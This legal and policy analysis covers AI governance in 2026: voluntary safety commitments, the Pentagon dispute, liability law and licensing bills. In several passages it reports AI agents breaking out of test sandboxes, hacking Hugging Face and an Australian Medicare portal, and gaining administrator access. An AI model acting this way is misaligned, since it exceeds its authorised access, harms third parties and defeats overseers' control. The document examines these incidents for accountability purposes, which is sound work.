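In mid-October 2026, the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations. According to CBS News's *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026), the investigation began in the summer, and the agency reportedly sought documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month, the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives, according to Axios's *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*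 (2026). Anthropic warned that the investigation could be costly and could change how it designs its models.

The FTC's inquiry fits a little awkwardly with the accord. Duball points out in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that when Trump listed the agencies that would deal with misuse of frontier models, he named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA but not the FTC. The FTC is still the federal agency best placed to make a company's safety claims enforceable. Its subpoenas can also produce the evidence that Wang and colleagues couldn't get from public documents.

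The FTC has not publicly accused either company of breaking a particular promise. To do so, it would need a claim specific enough to be false, such as "We test our models for cyberattack abilities before release", because a general claim like "We take safety seriously" is much harder to disprove. It would also have to show that the claim mattered to customers, which is easier for a statement on a product page than for one about conditions inside a training run.

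### A promise to pause, in three versions

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* illustrates how a promise can change lawfully. It sets out the protections the company's models need as they become more capable, and its early versions included a promise to stop if those protections weren't ready.

| Version | What Anthropic promised | When it could do otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | To pause scaling, or delay deployment, whenever its ability to build stronger models outran its ability to make them safe | In an "extreme emergency", such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that catastrophe was imminent |
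| 2.0, October 2024 | To apply set safeguards once a model crossed a capability threshold, and to pause training of stronger models if necessary | If a competitor crossed the threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards and posed a serious risk |
| 3.0, February 2026 | To publish safety goals and regular reports on risk, with no general promise to pause alone | The question mostly disappears, though Anthropic would still consider a delay if it led the race and saw a significant risk of catastrophe |

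Anthropic widened the exception to its commitment before dropping the commitment itself. Under version 1.0, it could loosen its restrictions only in circumstances that might never arise, and it undertook to consult governments. Version 2.0 could allow loosening in response to an ordinary commercial rival. Anthropic reasoned that its own models would add little risk if another developer had already released an equally dangerous one. It said it would then publicly acknowledge the danger and press the US government to regulate.

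By version 3.0, the company argued that a careful developer that paused alone could make the world less safe, because less careful developers would then set the pace. It also separated the measures it would take by itself from those it recommended for the whole industry. The argument is serious, and if it is right, it counts against relying on any single company's promise to pause, since a company is least likely to keep that promise when competition is fiercest.

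Anthropic published each change, so it would be hard to call any of them deceptive. SB 53 was in force by February 2026, but it allows published revisions of this kind. People who had supported or joined Anthropic because of the original promise might reasonably feel let down, but they have no obvious claim in court.

### A delay that no promise required

Nine months after dropping its general promise to pause, Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January 2027, to improve security and alignment. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced the delay on November 30, 2026, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, and wrote that no incident had prompted it. Anthropic also put off the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved, and said it would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on AI capabilities.

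No law required any of this, and none will stop Anthropic from ending the delay early. Other developers can keep training in the meantime, and Anthropic is continuing smaller-scale research. In *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026), forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days.

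The delay is still useful evidence that a developer will sometimes accept a disadvantage nobody could impose on it, and can do so within days of deciding to. But if one company's six-week delay gives the world two or three extra days, a delay would need to bind its competitors too to make much difference.

### Limits that the Pentagon would not accept

In a dispute with the Pentagon, Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use its AI model, Claude, for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused to accept any restrictions. When Anthropic would not drop these limits, the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label it can use to keep a supplier out of defense contracts.

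Courts have disagreed about the government's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk. In August 2026, a federal court in California found that one such designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On September 25, a federal appeals court voted 2–1 to uphold a parallel designation. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). The appeals ruling still stood in mid-November, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). Both rulings can stand for now because the two designations rest on different statutes.

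No statute specifically prohibits either of the uses that Anthropic wanted to rule out, and other law on them is limited. The Fourth Amendment restricts government searches, but it is unsettled how far it restricts agencies that buy people's data from brokers and analyze it with AI. A Pentagon directive requires appropriate human judgment over the use of force, but the Pentagon can rewrite it.

The lack of law left Anthropic free to be more careful than its competitors when it delayed training, but it also left the company without legal support when the Pentagon, a powerful customer, objected to its terms. If Congress had banned the two uses, the government could not lawfully have insisted on them, and Anthropic would not have needed its own terms to prevent them.

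The government's general position is also understandable. It is uncomfortable for a private company to decide what an elected government's armed forces may do with a product they have bought, and the next supplier might impose limits unrelated to safety. That is another reason for Congress to settle the question rather than leave it to whichever side has more leverage.

### Is an escape clause a loophole?

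The White House accord calls for an independent auditor but does not define independence, set qualifications or address conflicts of interest. Desai (2026) criticizes these omissions in *Schellman CEO*, under a headline about the accord's "giant loophole". A company could hire the firm that helped design its controls to audit them, or limit the audit to areas where it expects to do well. Desai runs a firm that sells this kind of assurance and would benefit from stricter requirements, but the criticism is sound. Even OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, said the companies would have to make the commitments "more specific".

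An outside auditor also appears to depend a good deal on what the company is willing to share. Duball relays a report that OpenAI fired three safety employees in the fall for allegedly sharing confidential information with outside evaluators. One of them had been the company's point of contact with METR and another evaluator, Redwood Research, during reviews of the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI said the employees had mishandled sensitive information outside its procedures.

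Under the five-question test, however, the undefined word is not a loophole in the law, because no federal rule requires a developer to have its models' controls audited. A company that hires a friendly auditor would be in much the same legal position if it hired none, apart from the risk of a deception claim.

The same goes for the exception in version 2.0 of Anthropic's policy. The company wrote both the promise and the exception, and anyone could read them together. One can ask whether a company has defeated the purpose lawmakers had in mind for a statute, but when a company makes a promise alone, it also decides the promise's purpose. The accord is slightly different because the government signed it too, so a sham audit would defeat a shared purpose.

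People who use "loophole" here are right that a company can claim credit for a promise while doing little. Wang and colleagues use the word for the lack of any monitoring of voluntary measures. But calling the gap a loophole suggests fixing it with a better definition, which would not create a duty. Even if the signatories added a perfect definition of independence to the accord, a company that ignored it would still face no penalty. A better definition would help outsiders see whether a company had kept its word, and would give the FTC something definite to work with.

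Federal law on outside audits of frontier models has a lacuna, at least for now. The incidents of 2026 are a serious reason to make a rule, and the lack of one does not appear to be a deliberate choice by Congress. Duball reports that Trump continues to oppose federal legislation and that Congress is at an impasse, but the president's preference is not a decision by Congress, and an impasse does not mean that Congress has agreed to have no rule. The accord itself leaves room for a statute by saying that "it may make sense to codify these steps".

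The diagnosis would change if the accord's wording became law. If Congress required "an independent external auditor" without defining "independent" or "external," a company that hired its own former consultants to get an easy report would be exploiting a true loophole.

### Do voluntary rules adapt faster?

The main argument for leaving these matters to voluntary commitments is speed, because a company can revise a commitment as soon as it learns something new. Wang and colleagues note that voluntary measures also let companies try different approaches, pursue goals other than avoiding legal risk, and use the same practices in countries with different laws.

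The dates give this argument some support. Illinois gave developers almost 18 months to prepare for its audits, whereas the six companies that signed the accord are due to hire their auditors about three months after signing. Anthropic's training delay came about even more quickly.

Hiring an auditor only starts an audit, and the Illinois law requires a published report while the accord's new deadlines do not. Companies can also strengthen or weaken their voluntary commitments. Anthropic changed its policy on pausing when competition made the old one difficult to keep, and a regulator would have found it much harder to drop a rule for that reason.

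Speed matters most where nobody yet knows what the right rule is, such as how good at hacking a model must be before it needs extra protection. It matters much less for rules that are unlikely to become outdated, such as the rule that an auditor should not review its own work.

### Making promises binding

There are several ways to give a promise legal force, and they suit different promises.

| Method | Who can enforce it | Can the developer change the promise? | Main weakness |
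|---|---|---|---|
| Statute | A regulator or attorney general | Only as far as the statute allows | Slow to pass and to amend |
| Government purchasing terms | The agency that buys the model | Only with the agency's agreement | Covers only suppliers, and the agency may want fewer limits |
| Private contract | The customer | Only with the customer's agreement | Protects the customer, not the public |
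| Deception law | The FTC and state attorneys general | Usually, if it announces the change first | Encourages vague promises |

Purchasing terms can work quickly. An agency could decide to buy models only from developers that have passed an independent audit. A supplier that knowingly lied about its audit to get paid could owe three times the government's losses under the False Claims Act. But this approach works only if the government wants the restrictions, and in the Pentagon dispute the buyer used its power to get rid of safety limits.

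Deception law already applies to every company that advertises its safety practices, so no new legislation is needed. It works best on precise claims about the present, so a company can reduce its exposure by promising less. It also doesn't cover a developer that has made no promises. Microsoft and Amazon made the White House commitments in 2023 but are not among the accord's six signatories.

Only a statute can fill the lacuna. Congress should turn the accord's promise of an outside audit into a duty for every large frontier developer. The law should bar auditors from reviewing controls they helped design, give them a right to the information they need, and set a deadline for their reports. An agency could set the technical standards by delegated rulemaking and update them as testing improves, which would keep much of the flexibility of voluntary rules.

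Until then, the companies could make their promises easier to check. Wang and colleagues suggest that signatories publish a report six months after making a commitment, explaining what they did to fulfil it. Reports on the accord would be due at the end of March 2027. The FTC could then compare them with the documents it has already demanded from Anthropic and OpenAI.

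## Break-ins by AI agents that nobody ordered: criminal law and liability

Breaking into someone else's computer is a crime in most countries, and a developer cannot opt out of criminal law the way it can withdraw a voluntary commitment. Yet by early December no criminal charges over the break-ins of 2026 had become public.

Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told a Senate hearing that if you replaced "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee" in the published accounts of the Hugging Face incident, they would read like an indictment with a confession in it (Johnson, 2026, *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*). But hacking laws punish people who mean to break in, and there is no sign that anyone at OpenAI wanted its agents to enter another company's servers.

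### The American hacking law

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), 18 U.S.C. § 1030, is the main U.S. federal hacking statute and contains four offences that might fit a break-in by an agent.

| Offence | Mental state for the entry | Mental state for the damage |
|---|---|---|
| Obtaining information through unauthorized access | Intentional | No damage needed |
| Sending harmful code | Knowing transmission | Intentional |
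| Unauthorized access that recklessly causes damage | Intentional | Reckless |
| Unauthorized access that causes damage and loss | Intentional | None |

"Damage" means impairing data or a system, so copying the answers to a test is not damage. The first offence therefore fits the Hugging Face incident best. Two of its elements are easy to establish, because the agents had no permission to enter and they obtained information.

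It is less obvious who "accessed" the computers. In August a federal appeals court considered a similar question about Perplexity, whose web browser includes an AI assistant that can shop on Amazon. Amazon had told Perplexity to keep the assistant out and sued when it didn't. Judge Smith (2026), in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI*, held that the assistant was "a tool, not a person", and that the customer using it, not Perplexity, had probably accessed Amazon's computers. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) notes that this may protect developers when their agents act at a user's direction. The ruling would probably not help OpenAI much, because OpenAI was running the agents itself, with no customer to hold responsible.

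The charge fails on intent. An agent may pursue a break-in deliberately, but it cannot be a defendant, and the people who could be defendants did not intend the break-in. The blogger seldo concludes in *Did OpenAI hack Hugging Face or didn't they?* that there is "nobody to charge". Justice Department policy makes a prosecution harder still, because prosecutors must be ready to prove that the defendant knew at the time of the facts that made the access unauthorized. Leonard Bailey, a former head of the department's cybersecurity unit, told Johnson that he would not be looking at a CFAA charge under the present statute.

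### Recklessness and repeated incidents

Some lawyers think a prosecution is possible for the offence of recklessly causing damage (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, *AI Gone Rogue*, 2026). A prosecutor could argue that OpenAI disregarded a known risk when it gave highly capable models a hacking task, reduced their safeguards, and left the test environment with one link to outside software.

*Above the Law*, a legal news site, doubts that the test was criminally reckless. The site regards removing safeguards as the standard way to measure a model's hacking ability, and OpenAI had tried to keep its models contained. Even a very reckless test would not be enough, because recklessness applies only to the damage, as the table shows. The prosecutor must still prove that somebody intended the access.

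Cohen and colleagues cite two cases, but neither closes this gap. In 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student, released a program that spread through university, government and military computers and did far more damage than he intended. An appeals court upheld his conviction, but Morris had written the program to enter those computers. In the other case, a court allowed a customer to sue Porsche over a remote software update that allegedly damaged a car's system. Porsche meant to send the update, even if it did not mean to cause damage.

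Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer who advises on AI, gave Johnson a better argument: only the first developer whose agents broke out could claim not to have known that this might happen, and by the third or fourth incident nobody can. OpenAI has told the California Attorney General that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

However, a developer can know that some agent will eventually break in without intending or knowing about any particular break-in. OpenAI's review of past incidents covered billions of runs. If those 80 cases were all it found, fewer than one run in ten million went wrong. A developer with that record can be nearly certain that some future run will escape, even though the next one almost certainly won't. Repeated incidents are therefore strong evidence of recklessness or negligence, but fairly weak evidence of intent.

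President Trump's executive order of June 2026 directs the Attorney General to prioritize CFAA cases against people who use AI to gain illegal access to computers. The order may lead to more investigations, but a president cannot remove an element from a crime that Congress defined.

### The British law

HSF Kramer's *When an AI agent escapes the sandbox* (2026) finds it "less clear" how Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 applies to agents. It quotes section 1, which applies to a person who makes a computer do something "with intent to secure access to any program or data" on any computer. The intended access must be unauthorized, and the person must know that it is.

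| Element | American offence of obtaining information | British offence under section 1 | If an agent escapes from a developer's test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defendant | "Whoever", including a company | A person, including a company | Present |
| Act | Accessing a computer | Causing a computer to perform a function | Arguable in the US; present in the UK, since the developer started the agents |
| Authority | None, or exceeded | None for the intended access | Present in the US; missing in the UK |
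| Result | Obtaining information | None needed | Present |
| Intent | To access the computer | To access any program or data | Missing in the US; present in the UK |
| Knowledge | Of the facts that made the access unauthorized | That the access is unauthorized | Missing in both |

The prosecution also fails in Britain, though for a slightly different reason. A developer that runs a hacking test does meet the Computer Misuse Act's requirement of intent, because it wants its agents to get into the data on its test machines, and the Act does not require the intent to concern any particular computer. But the developer owns those machines, so the access it intends is authorized. When its agents then get into somebody else's machines, the developer did not intend that access.

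A separate British offence, in section 3, covers people who recklessly impair a computer. It applies only if they know their act is unauthorized, so it has the same limit as the American offence of reckless damage.

### Companies, and the limits on judges

Courts judge a company's mental state by that of its people. An American company can be guilty if an employee commits a crime at work, partly for the company's benefit. English courts have traditionally looked for a guilty person among those senior enough to represent the company. Neither approach makes the company guilty if every employee is innocent. Some American courts have added together what different employees knew, so a company might "know" that its test environment was weak and that its agents were trying to leave it. But this combined knowledge would still not amount to an intention to enter Hugging Face's systems.

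An essay in Just Security argues that the unpredictability of generative AI may shield developers from liability for crimes that require knowledge or willfulness. But courts often treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge, which works as a kind of anti-avoidance rule. If a manager tells an agent to obtain a competitor's price list and adds that nobody needs to hear how, a court could infer that the manager intended a break-in, which would be an ordinary breach of the law.

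If nobody intended the break-in, judges have little room to extend the law to cover it. Under the rule of lenity, American courts resolve ambiguity in a criminal statute in the defendant's favor, since people should be able to tell in advance what is a crime. Judges therefore should not stretch the word "intentionally" to cover an accident. Smith notes that the rule applies to the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) even in civil cases, because the same words define both the crime and the civil claim.

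### What Hugging Face would have to prove

The CFAA lets victims sue if they lose at least $5,000 in a year, including the cost of investigating and repairing the damage. OpenAI's agents performed about 17,000 actions during the break-in, so Hugging Face's costs probably exceeded $5,000. Cohen and colleagues see a possible claim based on recklessness or foreseeability. But the victim must first prove a violation of the Act, which requires intent, and that is missing here. In 2001, Congress also barred claims under the Act for negligent software design.

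Ordinary negligence law doesn't require intent. Hugging Face would have to prove that OpenAI owed it a duty of care, that OpenAI was careless, and that the carelessness caused a loss that the law compensates. The weak containment would help to prove carelessness, and the chain from the test to the break-in is short.

The type of loss may be the biggest obstacle to compensation. Hugging Face seems to have lost mainly staff time and money, and American courts often refuse to compensate purely financial losses when the victim had no prior relationship with the defendant. In 2019, for example, California's Supreme Court rejected claims from businesses that lost customers when a large gas leak drove people out of the area. A court could treat a break-in differently because the agents entered the victim's own systems, but that outcome is uncertain.

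No court will decide this soon, because Hugging Face has chosen not to sue, according to reporting by *MIT Technology Review* that *Media Monitor* (2026) summarizes. Hugging Face still has until about July 2028 to bring a CFAA claim.

Victims might also sue under product liability law. Florida sued OpenAI in June, and The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI* lists two product liability claims and two negligence claims among the ten in the complaint. The case concerns ChatGPT rather than break-ins, but it could help establish whether American courts treat a model as a product. Even if Florida wins, a victim of an internal test would face the objection that product liability applies mainly to those who sell or distribute products.

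### The Australian Medicare portal

On June 19, 2026, an internal OpenAI agent broke into a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) sets out the events in order, based on documents released in parliament in November.

The agent's task was to research medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from another health agency, it found a flaw in the Medicare site and retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by August 12, but OpenAI did not tell Services Australia, the agency responsible, until September 10. It wrote to an address meant for tips from the public, where staff noticed the email about 36 hours later. The prime minister's office found out nine days after OpenAI sent the email. OpenAI told the agency it had found no evidence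 that the agent reached patients' records or personal information.

Australia's Criminal Code has an offence much like Britain's. The prosecution must prove that someone caused access to restricted data, intended to cause it, and knew it was unauthorized. The Code is unusual in letting prosecutors attribute fault to a company by proving that its corporate culture encouraged, tolerated or led to the offence. If OpenAI's managers had accepted break-ins as a normal part of research, prosecutors might be able to use this rule to establish intent and knowledge. A company that was merely slow to notice the break-ins would be much harder to convict.

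In a negligence claim, it would count against OpenAI that the agent was doing an ordinary task, research on medical spending. If the agent had been in a hacking test, the company could argue that it had to reduce safeguards to measure hacking ability, but the research needed no such ability. Services Australia would still have to show a loss that the courts compensate, and it may have lost little beyond its staff's time. As of early December there was no public sign of a prosecution or a lawsuit. The government had set up a taskforce, ordered a rapid review, and planned to introduce a law on AI safety in 2027.

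### California's suit against OpenAI

Public authorities can sue even if they have suffered no loss themselves. In August, 15 states demanded answers from OpenAI about the Hugging Face incident, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. California opened a formal investigation and served a subpoena on the company at the end of September, according to the California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). The state sued on November 16.

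The complaint rejects the idea of "rogue" AI and calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", on the grounds that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment and, over several weeks, missed signs that agents had escaped. It also alleges that agents obtained administrator-level access to OpenAI's own critical systems.

California's two main claims require different proof:

- **Unfair competition.** The state must prove an unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practice. A practice can be fraudulent if it is likely to deceive the public, even if the company didn't mean to deceive anyone. California alleges that OpenAI promised secure test environments and robust monitoring and provided neither.
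- **Public nuisance.** The state must prove a substantial and unreasonable interference with a right that the public shares, affecting a considerable number of people. The usual examples are pollution and blocked roads.

The deception claim looks stronger, since the court can compare OpenAI's statements with its records. The nuisance claim is harder to support because the known break-ins had relatively few victims, although California argues that any computer on the internet could be the next target. California courts have allowed nuisance claims against companies that promoted lead paint for use in homes while knowing its dangers. In 2021, however, Oklahoma's highest court refused to apply nuisance law to opioid sales.

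Neither claim requires proof that anyone intended a break-in. The case is at its first stage, and no court has ruled on any of the allegations, which OpenAI disputes.

### Product liability in Europe

The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products that reach the market or enter service after December 9, 2026. It expressly treats software as a product and makes manufacturers pay for harm caused by defects even if they were careful, so claimants don't have to prove intent. But it limits who can claim and what kinds of harm they can claim for.

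| Victim of a defective agent | Can the victim claim? |
|---|---|
| A patient injured when a hospital's system fails | Yes, for the injury |
| A private person who loses family photographs | Yes, for the destroyed data |
| A freelance designer who loses client files | No, because the data was for professional use |
| A company that pays to investigate a break-in | No, because only individuals can claim |

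Hugging Face and Services Australia would both be in the last row.

Manufacturers also have a defence if they never placed the product on the market or put it into service. In 2001, the EU's highest court explained that under the previous directive this mainly covers cases where somebody else removed the product from the manufacturing process, for example by stealing it. In the article by Soares, Gianmarco Gori asked whether a developer could similarly argue that an AI product left its control against the developer's will, and whether "I didn't want this to happen" should be enough.

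The defence depends on whether the developer released the product, not on how well the product was guarded. Even a careless developer might therefore succeed with an unreleased model, although an escape caused by poor containment is not much like a theft. The defence would be much weaker once the developer had put the agent to commercial use in the EU.

The Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, in 2022. It would have helped victims, including companies, who sue for negligence under national law by letting courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a defendant's fault caused the AI's harmful output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Victims can still sue for negligence, but they have to prove their cases under national rules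 of evidence.

### Lacuna in criminal law, coverage in civil law

The criminal law has a lacuna for developers that carelessly let an agent break in. The CFAA's wording does not cover the case, and its purpose probably doesn't either, since the appeals court in the Perplexity case described Congress's aim as preventing *intentional* intrusion. In 1986 Congress replaced "knowingly" with "intentionally" in the offence of obtaining information, partly to spare careless people who entered a file by mistake. But a company whose software plans an attack is very different from a person who opens the wrong file, and nothing suggests that Congress chose to exempt the company.

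Someone who thinks the Act is meant to protect computer owners would instead call it under-inclusive. Legislators would still have to fix it, because the rule of lenity prevents judges from doing so. Sokhansanj also thinks Congress may need to act (*Can the Law Stop AI Hackers?*, 2026).

General civil law already covers much of the rest. A careless developer can be liable for negligence, although it is uncertain how far this extends to purely financial losses, and consumer protection law covers false claims about safety. The EU deliberately left companies unable to claim under its product liability rules. The lack of easier rules of proof is also deliberate, since the Commission withdrew its proposal for them.

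Legislators could choose among three fixes.

| Fix | What the other side must prove | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| New offence | The developer consciously ran a serious risk without reasonable safeguards | Fear of prosecution may discourage developers from looking for incidents |
| Duty of care | The developer was careless and caused the loss | The evidence is inside the company |
| Strict liability | The agent broke in and caused the loss | Careful developers pay too, which may discourage useful tests |

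US senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy have introduced a bill that would make operators and developers of agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking (Graham, October 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*). The bill would apply to developers that lacked reasonable safeguards and knew, or should have known, that their agents could hack, according to a Taiwanese news report (葉, 2026, *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*). "Should have known" is an ordinary test for civil damages, but it is harsh for a crime, especially since Murphy has said executives could go to prison. Requiring conscious recklessness for criminal liability would be fairer.

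The threat of prison could also make developers search less carefully for break-ins by their models. Anthropic found its models' break-ins by searching its records, and two of the three victims had not noticed. Civil liability creates some of the same temptation, so either fix would work better with a duty to report.

Jack Nelson, a security executive at the software company Ivanti, offered the analogy of a tiger's owner, who is responsible for what the tiger does if the owner leaves its cage unlocked (Tucker, 2026, *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability*). The law in most common-law countries is stricter, and makes the owner of a wild animal pay for the harm it does even if the cage was locked, because the owner chose to keep something dangerous and the neighbors had no say.

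That reasoning fits a developer's own tests and internal use quite well. Hugging Face had no part in OpenAI's test and no way to inspect it, while OpenAI could improve its containment or buy insurance. Legislatures should therefore make developers strictly liable for break-ins by agents they run themselves, and should state in the law that this liability covers a victim's investigation and repair costs. A duty of care suits agents that customers run better, since the customer's instructions may be the real cause. The new criminal offence should cover only developers that knew of a serious risk of a break-in and still ran the agent without reasonable safeguards.

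## Training and releasing a model without permission

Criminal law and liability rules apply after an agent has caused harm, whereas a licensing system lets the government examine a product beforehand and refuse it. No American statute requires a developer to get approval before training or releasing a frontier model, and none limits the use of AI to build more capable AI. The laws in California, New York and Illinois require documents and reports, but a developer that files them can release its model without waiting for an answer.

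Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, has complained that AI is "less regulated than the average food truck", according to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*. The comparison is fair when it comes to permission, since a food truck usually needs a permit before it opens and an AI developer needs none to train or release a model. Part of this gap is deliberate, because the White House considered pre-release screening this year and ruled out making it compulsory.

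### Permission in Europe and in nuclear power

The EU does not license frontier models either. The Commission can seek to have a model restricted or recalled after its release, but this power works poorly when the model's weights are public, because nobody can retrieve the copies people have already downloaded.

American nuclear reactors need permission at both stages. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, a company needs a construction permit to build a reactor and an operating licence to run it, although it can now apply for both at once. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission must find that the plant will adequately protect public health and safety. Research reactors need a licence too, but Congress told the commission to regulate them as lightly as safety allows. The EU AI Act, by contrast, fully exempts much of the research done before release.

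| | Permission to build or train? | Permission to operate or release? | Power to stop it later? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier model, US federal law | No | No | No dedicated power |
| Frontier model, EU AI Act | No | No, but the provider must notify the Commission | Yes, the Commission can seek restriction, withdrawal or recall |
| Nuclear reactor, US federal law | Yes | Yes | Yes, the regulator can suspend or revoke the licence |

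### The executive order of June 2026

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on June 2, 2026. Most of it is about cybersecurity, and only Section 3 deals with the release of frontier models. The order gave several agencies 60 days to develop a classified way of measuring how good AI models are at hacking. The Director of the National Security Agency, after consulting other officials, decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model".

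This category differs from the state laws' "frontier model" category, which depends on training compute. A model trained with 10^27 operations that could help someone design a pathogen but was bad at hacking would be a frontier model in California but not a covered model under the order.

The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework with developers. A developer can ask whether a model it is working on is covered, and can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days. That access comes before the planned release to "other trusted partners", whom the developer and the government select together. News reports often describe it as a review before release, which is broader than the order's wording. If a developer plans to give a model to a group of banks on October 1, it could give the government access on September 1. It could then release the model to the public on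 October 2 or wait until the new year, because the order sets no period for public release.

The order also sets no minimum number of days, so a developer could offer five or none. The government has no power under the order to block a model it finds alarming. Section 3(c) states that nothing in the section authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing or releasing AI models.

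This clause prevents officials from finding a power to license in Section 3, but it doesn't forbid licensing altogether. Section 5 preserves any powers agencies already have under other laws. The clause also doesn't give developers an express right to release models without approval, so Congress could require a licence without contradicting it.

Some lawyers wonder how voluntary the arrangement will be in practice. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) suggests the government might use early access to extract concessions from developers, and notes that officials could widen or narrow the classified threshold without telling the public. Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* says that taking part may become an industry norm. A developer that sells to the government would presumably find it awkward to refuse. But such a norm would create no enforceable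 duty to take part.

### Who decided to leave it out

Section 3(c) is good evidence that the omission was deliberate, because whoever wrote a clause ruling out a licensing requirement must have considered one. The events before the signing support this. Trump declined to sign an earlier version on May 21, explaining, as quoted by PBS, that he didn't want to get in the way of the American lead over China. That draft proposed only voluntary government screening of AI products before release, according to The Washington Times (2026). Bloomberg Government's *Trump AI Framework Would Preempt State Laws* (2026) reported that the White House had urged Congress in March not to create a new federal rulemaking agency for AI.

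However, as with outside audits, the president has deliberately chosen not to require a licence, while Congress has left the question open. No licensing bill has reached Trump's desk. Even the milder federal evaluation bill from 2025, which would fine developers at least $1 million a day for not taking part, had not had a floor debate as of the last update to Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*.

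Neither courts nor agencies can fill a gap like this. A court applies existing rules to a dispute, and it can interpret a rule in light of its purpose only if there is a rule to interpret. In the state's nuisance case, California's judges might order OpenAI to stop a particular activity, but they could not set up an office that receives applications and decides which models are safe. Judges who read a licensing requirement into an older statute would also be overruling officials who considered and rejected the idea.

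A federal agency has only the powers Congress gives it. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court held that an agency needs clear authorization from Congress to decide questions of great economic and political significance. Whether to require a licence for every frontier model would surely be such a question. President Biden's 2023 order on AI, which AGORA's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* lists as defunct, relied on existing powers under the Defense Production Act, a Cold War statute on industrial supply. It made developers report their largest training runs but did not try to make them ask permission.

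### AI that builds better AI

The other half of the gap looks more like a true lacuna. In "recursive self-improvement", an AI system helps design a better system, which helps design a better one still. Each round could go faster than the last and leave people little time to notice mistakes. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) cites METR's estimate that Anthropic's models were recently improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research and development.

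That is a serious case for some kind of rule, and no American lawmaking body appears to have considered the matter and chosen not to regulate it. Section 3(c) of the executive order mentions the "development" of models, but it is about permits, and a limit on how much research a company hands over to AI would not be a permit. While Anthropic delays its next training run, for example, no law stops a competitor from letting its AI agents run more experiments.

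### What a statute would have to contain

A working statute must specify whom it binds, what triggers it, what those parties must do, who enforces it and what happens if they disobey. The June order has a trigger and something like an enforcing authority, but no duty and no sanction.

Several bills have all or most of the parts. Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. Representative Ro Khanna announced a Human Control Over AI Act a few days later, and *'Civilizational extinction risk'* (Stan, 2026) describes its contents. On December 7, California Attorney General Rob Bonta and state senator Josh Becker introduced a narrower bill, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, according to Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026).

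| | Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Human Control Over AI Act | Keeping Human Control of AI Act (California) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is bound | Any person or company | Frontier labs and their employees | The five fastest-moving labs |
| Trigger | Superintelligence, a "precursor" trait, or 10^25 operations of training | Self-improvement; training or deploying a frontier model | Computing power spent on self-improvement |
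| Duty | Never build the banned systems; pause other advanced AI, then seek approval | Obtain the agency's approval or a licence | Stay under a cap and file monthly safety reports that an independent party verifies |
| Authority | A new Department of Artificial Intelligence | A new federal agency | The state's emergency services office, which would adjust the cap every quarter |

The federal bills carry severe penalties. In *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar say that under their bill individuals could face up to 20 years in prison and companies a "corporate death penalty", which they compare to the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. According to Reason, the bill's criminal provisions cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones. Khanna's bill would punish employees who disable safeguards or knowingly deploy an unauthorized system, and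 would require companies to buy extensive liability insurance before releasing a model.

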